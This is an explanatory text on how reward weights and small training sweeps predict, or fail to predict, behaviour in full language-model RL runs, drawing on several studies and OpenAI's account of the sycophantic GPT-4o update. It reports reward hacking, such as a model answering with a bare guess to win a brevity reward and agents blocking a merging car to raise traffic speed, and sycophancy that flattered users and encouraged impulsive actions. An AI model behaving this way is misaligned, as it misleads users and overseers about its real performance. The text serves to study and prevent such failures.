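In an early sweep on a language model, small changes in a reward weight had clear effects. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small model by today's standards, to answer questions from reference passages. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied only the relevance weight, keeping factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

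| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

The relevance model penalized background information, so raising its weight led to short, direct answers that drew less on the passages. These answers were less complete and also less factual, even though the factuality weight hadn't changed. Wu and colleagues averaged each figure over three runs but don't give the spread. They read 30 examples by hand, and 24 fitted the pattern.

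The same experiments show that extrapolating from a sweep can be misleading. A straight line through the three lengths gives an average length of about 146 at a relevance weight of zero. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average was 179 on a separate set of questions, and the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Stopping early would also have been misleading, because completeness fell at first but ended above its starting value, while relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined.

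Singh and colleagues found a more extreme case. They added a reward for promising intermediate steps in a mathematics solution, estimating how promising each step was by sampling continuations from it. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy was within 3 points of training without the reward, over 14 paired seeds. At a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower. A sweep that ended at 1 would not have shown this drop. The clearest signs of it were the KL divergence from the starting policy, about 30 times that of the low-weight runs, and a sharp rise in the randomness of the model's outputs. Response length would not have revealed the drop, because it stayed within 1 percent of the length in the low-weight runs.

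Other recent sweeps covered narrow ranges and found small effects on overall scores. *ProSR* (2026), which trains vision-language models to reason about space, varied two reward weights between 0.05 and 0.2. The average benchmark score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3, but one measure of faults in the reasoning process fell by a factor of about 11, from 0.0186 to 0.0017, then rose to 0.0049. A developer who looked only at the benchmark average would have missed these changes. *MIC* (2026), which explains mismatches between images and claims, compared three sets of weights. Individual metrics fluctuated, but no set was consistently best.

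A difference of a point or two may be due to chance if scores vary that much between seeds. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a study of video reasoning, found that fixed weights favoring accuracy raised three accuracy scores by 2.3 to 3.4 points over ordinary GRPO. The standard deviation over three seeds was 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The length-weight experiment on GDPO has only one reported result per weight, so its differences can't be checked this way.

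In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test treated them as coming from different distributions. The researchers also multiplied all rewards by a constant, which leaves the best policy the same. The effects were large but inconsistent across tasks and constants, and in one task the robot failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. These scaling experiments used DDPG, which is more sensitive to reward scale than GRPO because it learns to predict the size of future rewards, but variation between seeds is a concern for other algorithms too.

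Henderson and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a set of runs is large enough. The developer raises all the results by, say, 25 percent, draws many random resamples of the original and raised results, and counts how often the difference is statistically significant. If it rarely is, the sweep needs more seeds. To judge PoEM's errors, Hamidieh and colleagues compared them with those of a second training run.

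### Whether a safe weight stays safe

A small run may differ from the full one in both length and model size, and either difference can change the effect of a weight. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on correctness plus a second reward such as brevity. In many runs, the second reward rose toward its maximum while correctness collapsed. One model, asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, learned to reply with just a guess, 1, when the correct answer is 4. Lowering the weight on the second reward only delayed the collapse, so a short test at a low weight could look safe even though the full run would collapse.

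Li and colleagues also found that a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another. A simplified version of their mathematical model suggests why. Suppose that no response to a prompt can be both short and correct, and that correctness has weight 1 and brevity has weight $w$. A short guess earns $w$, while a serious attempt earns the model's success rate $\rho$ on average. Guessing earns more reward whenever $w$ is greater than $\rho$. A brevity weight of 0.3 is safe on a problem the model solves 40 percent of the time, but not on one it solves 20 percent of the time. A developer can compare $w$ with the success rates of both the small and the large model before trusting the small run.

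Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct largely avoided the problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model produced at least one correct answer in four attempts on 58.1 percent of problems under this conditional reward, compared with 22.0 percent under a plain sum.

By this arithmetic, larger models should tolerate higher brevity weights because they solve more problems. But a more capable model can also find exploits that a smaller one can't. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated environments: highway traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards, made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, and measured a separate "true" reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly as the agents' behavior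 changed, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

Four of the nine flawed rewards contained the right components with the wrong weights.

| Environment | Component with too little weight | True reward fell with size | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Health cost | No | No |
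| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No | No |

Wrong weights caused a sudden shift in only one of the four cases. Another reward in the COVID environment also produced a shift. It left out political cost, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. The clearest example was a traffic reward that used the wrong component, average speed in place of commuting time. Larger networks learned to stop a car from merging onto the highway, which let highway traffic move faster but kept the people in that car from ever getting to work.

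A test that varies one factor, such as network size, can miss a problem that appears when another varies, such as training time. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement caused no misalignment as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on such a reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Checking the correlation between the flawed and true rewards wouldn't have been enough either, since it was positive in most cases where the true reward fell. All these agents were small networks trained from scratch, so sudden shifts may be much more or less common in language models.

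### Extrapolating learning curves

More recent work has had considerable success in predicting long runs from short ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's pass rate grows with training compute $C$. They fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^b}$$

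where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the pass rate up to 100,000. Three runs with the same settings gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

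Fitting a curve is better than comparing two short runs at the same point. Khatri and colleagues compared limits on response length of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. By their fitted values, after 4,000 GPU-hours the model with the lower limit had made 70 percent of its eventual gain and the model with the higher limit only 12 percent, but the higher limit had the higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.610. Early leads can also shrink. A model that Singh and colleagues trained on prompts of medium difficulty led by 2.6 points early in training and by 0.8 points at the end.

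This success doesn't yet extend to several weighted rewards. Khatri and colleagues scored each response 1 if correct and −1 if not. They tested a length penalty on correct responses and three normalization rules, and found similar performance in each case, but they didn't vary the weights. They also trained on mathematics and code together and could extrapolate the curve for each, but each response received only a correctness reward. They leave more structured rewards to future work.

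The curve can only rise toward a ceiling, so it can't describe quality that peaks and then falls, or a component that declines as another improves. It doesn't predict instability either. A standard GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training typically became unstable when 10 to 15 percent of responses hit the limit, so this share is worth logging in small runs.

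Even for a single reward, forecasts are reliable only modestly beyond the range of the fitted data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Its curves explained an average of over 99 percent of the variation in the data used to fit them, so a close fit does not guarantee a good forecast. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a language model could read the existing logs and choose which small run to train next, but they have not yet tested their forecasters inside an ongoing research project.

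Small runs leave the forecast uncertain, so a developer can treat the start of the full run as one more test. The developer would predict beforehand a range for each behavior at a few early checkpoints, and would pause training if a result fell outside its range.

### The GPT-4o update

A sweep can check only the behaviors on its list. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's account from the time of the withdrawal.

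OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's training and testing in more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

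OpenAI had run four kinds of checks before the release:

- Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers who talked with the model didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt that its behavior was slightly off.
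- In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.

OpenAI trusted the measured results more than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and testing.

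The account also shows that testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect, since each change had looked beneficial individually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points toward flattery. With any one change, the honest response still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, the flattering one scores 0.2 points higher. A developer can catch this by training a model with all the changes, then repeating the training with each change left out in turn. In the example, removing any one change would make the honest response score higher again.

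Readers can look for behaviors that nobody listed, for instance by comparing pairs of responses from the old and new models without knowing which is which, and describing any difference they notice. A recurring complaint can then become a measure applied to every run in the sweep. After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

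OpenAI's account shows that sycophancy rose after an update that included a new reward signal, and that OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the rise. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". It gives no reward weights, and some of the changes, such as memory, weren't rewards. Retraining the model without the new signal would have tested the signal's role directly, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.
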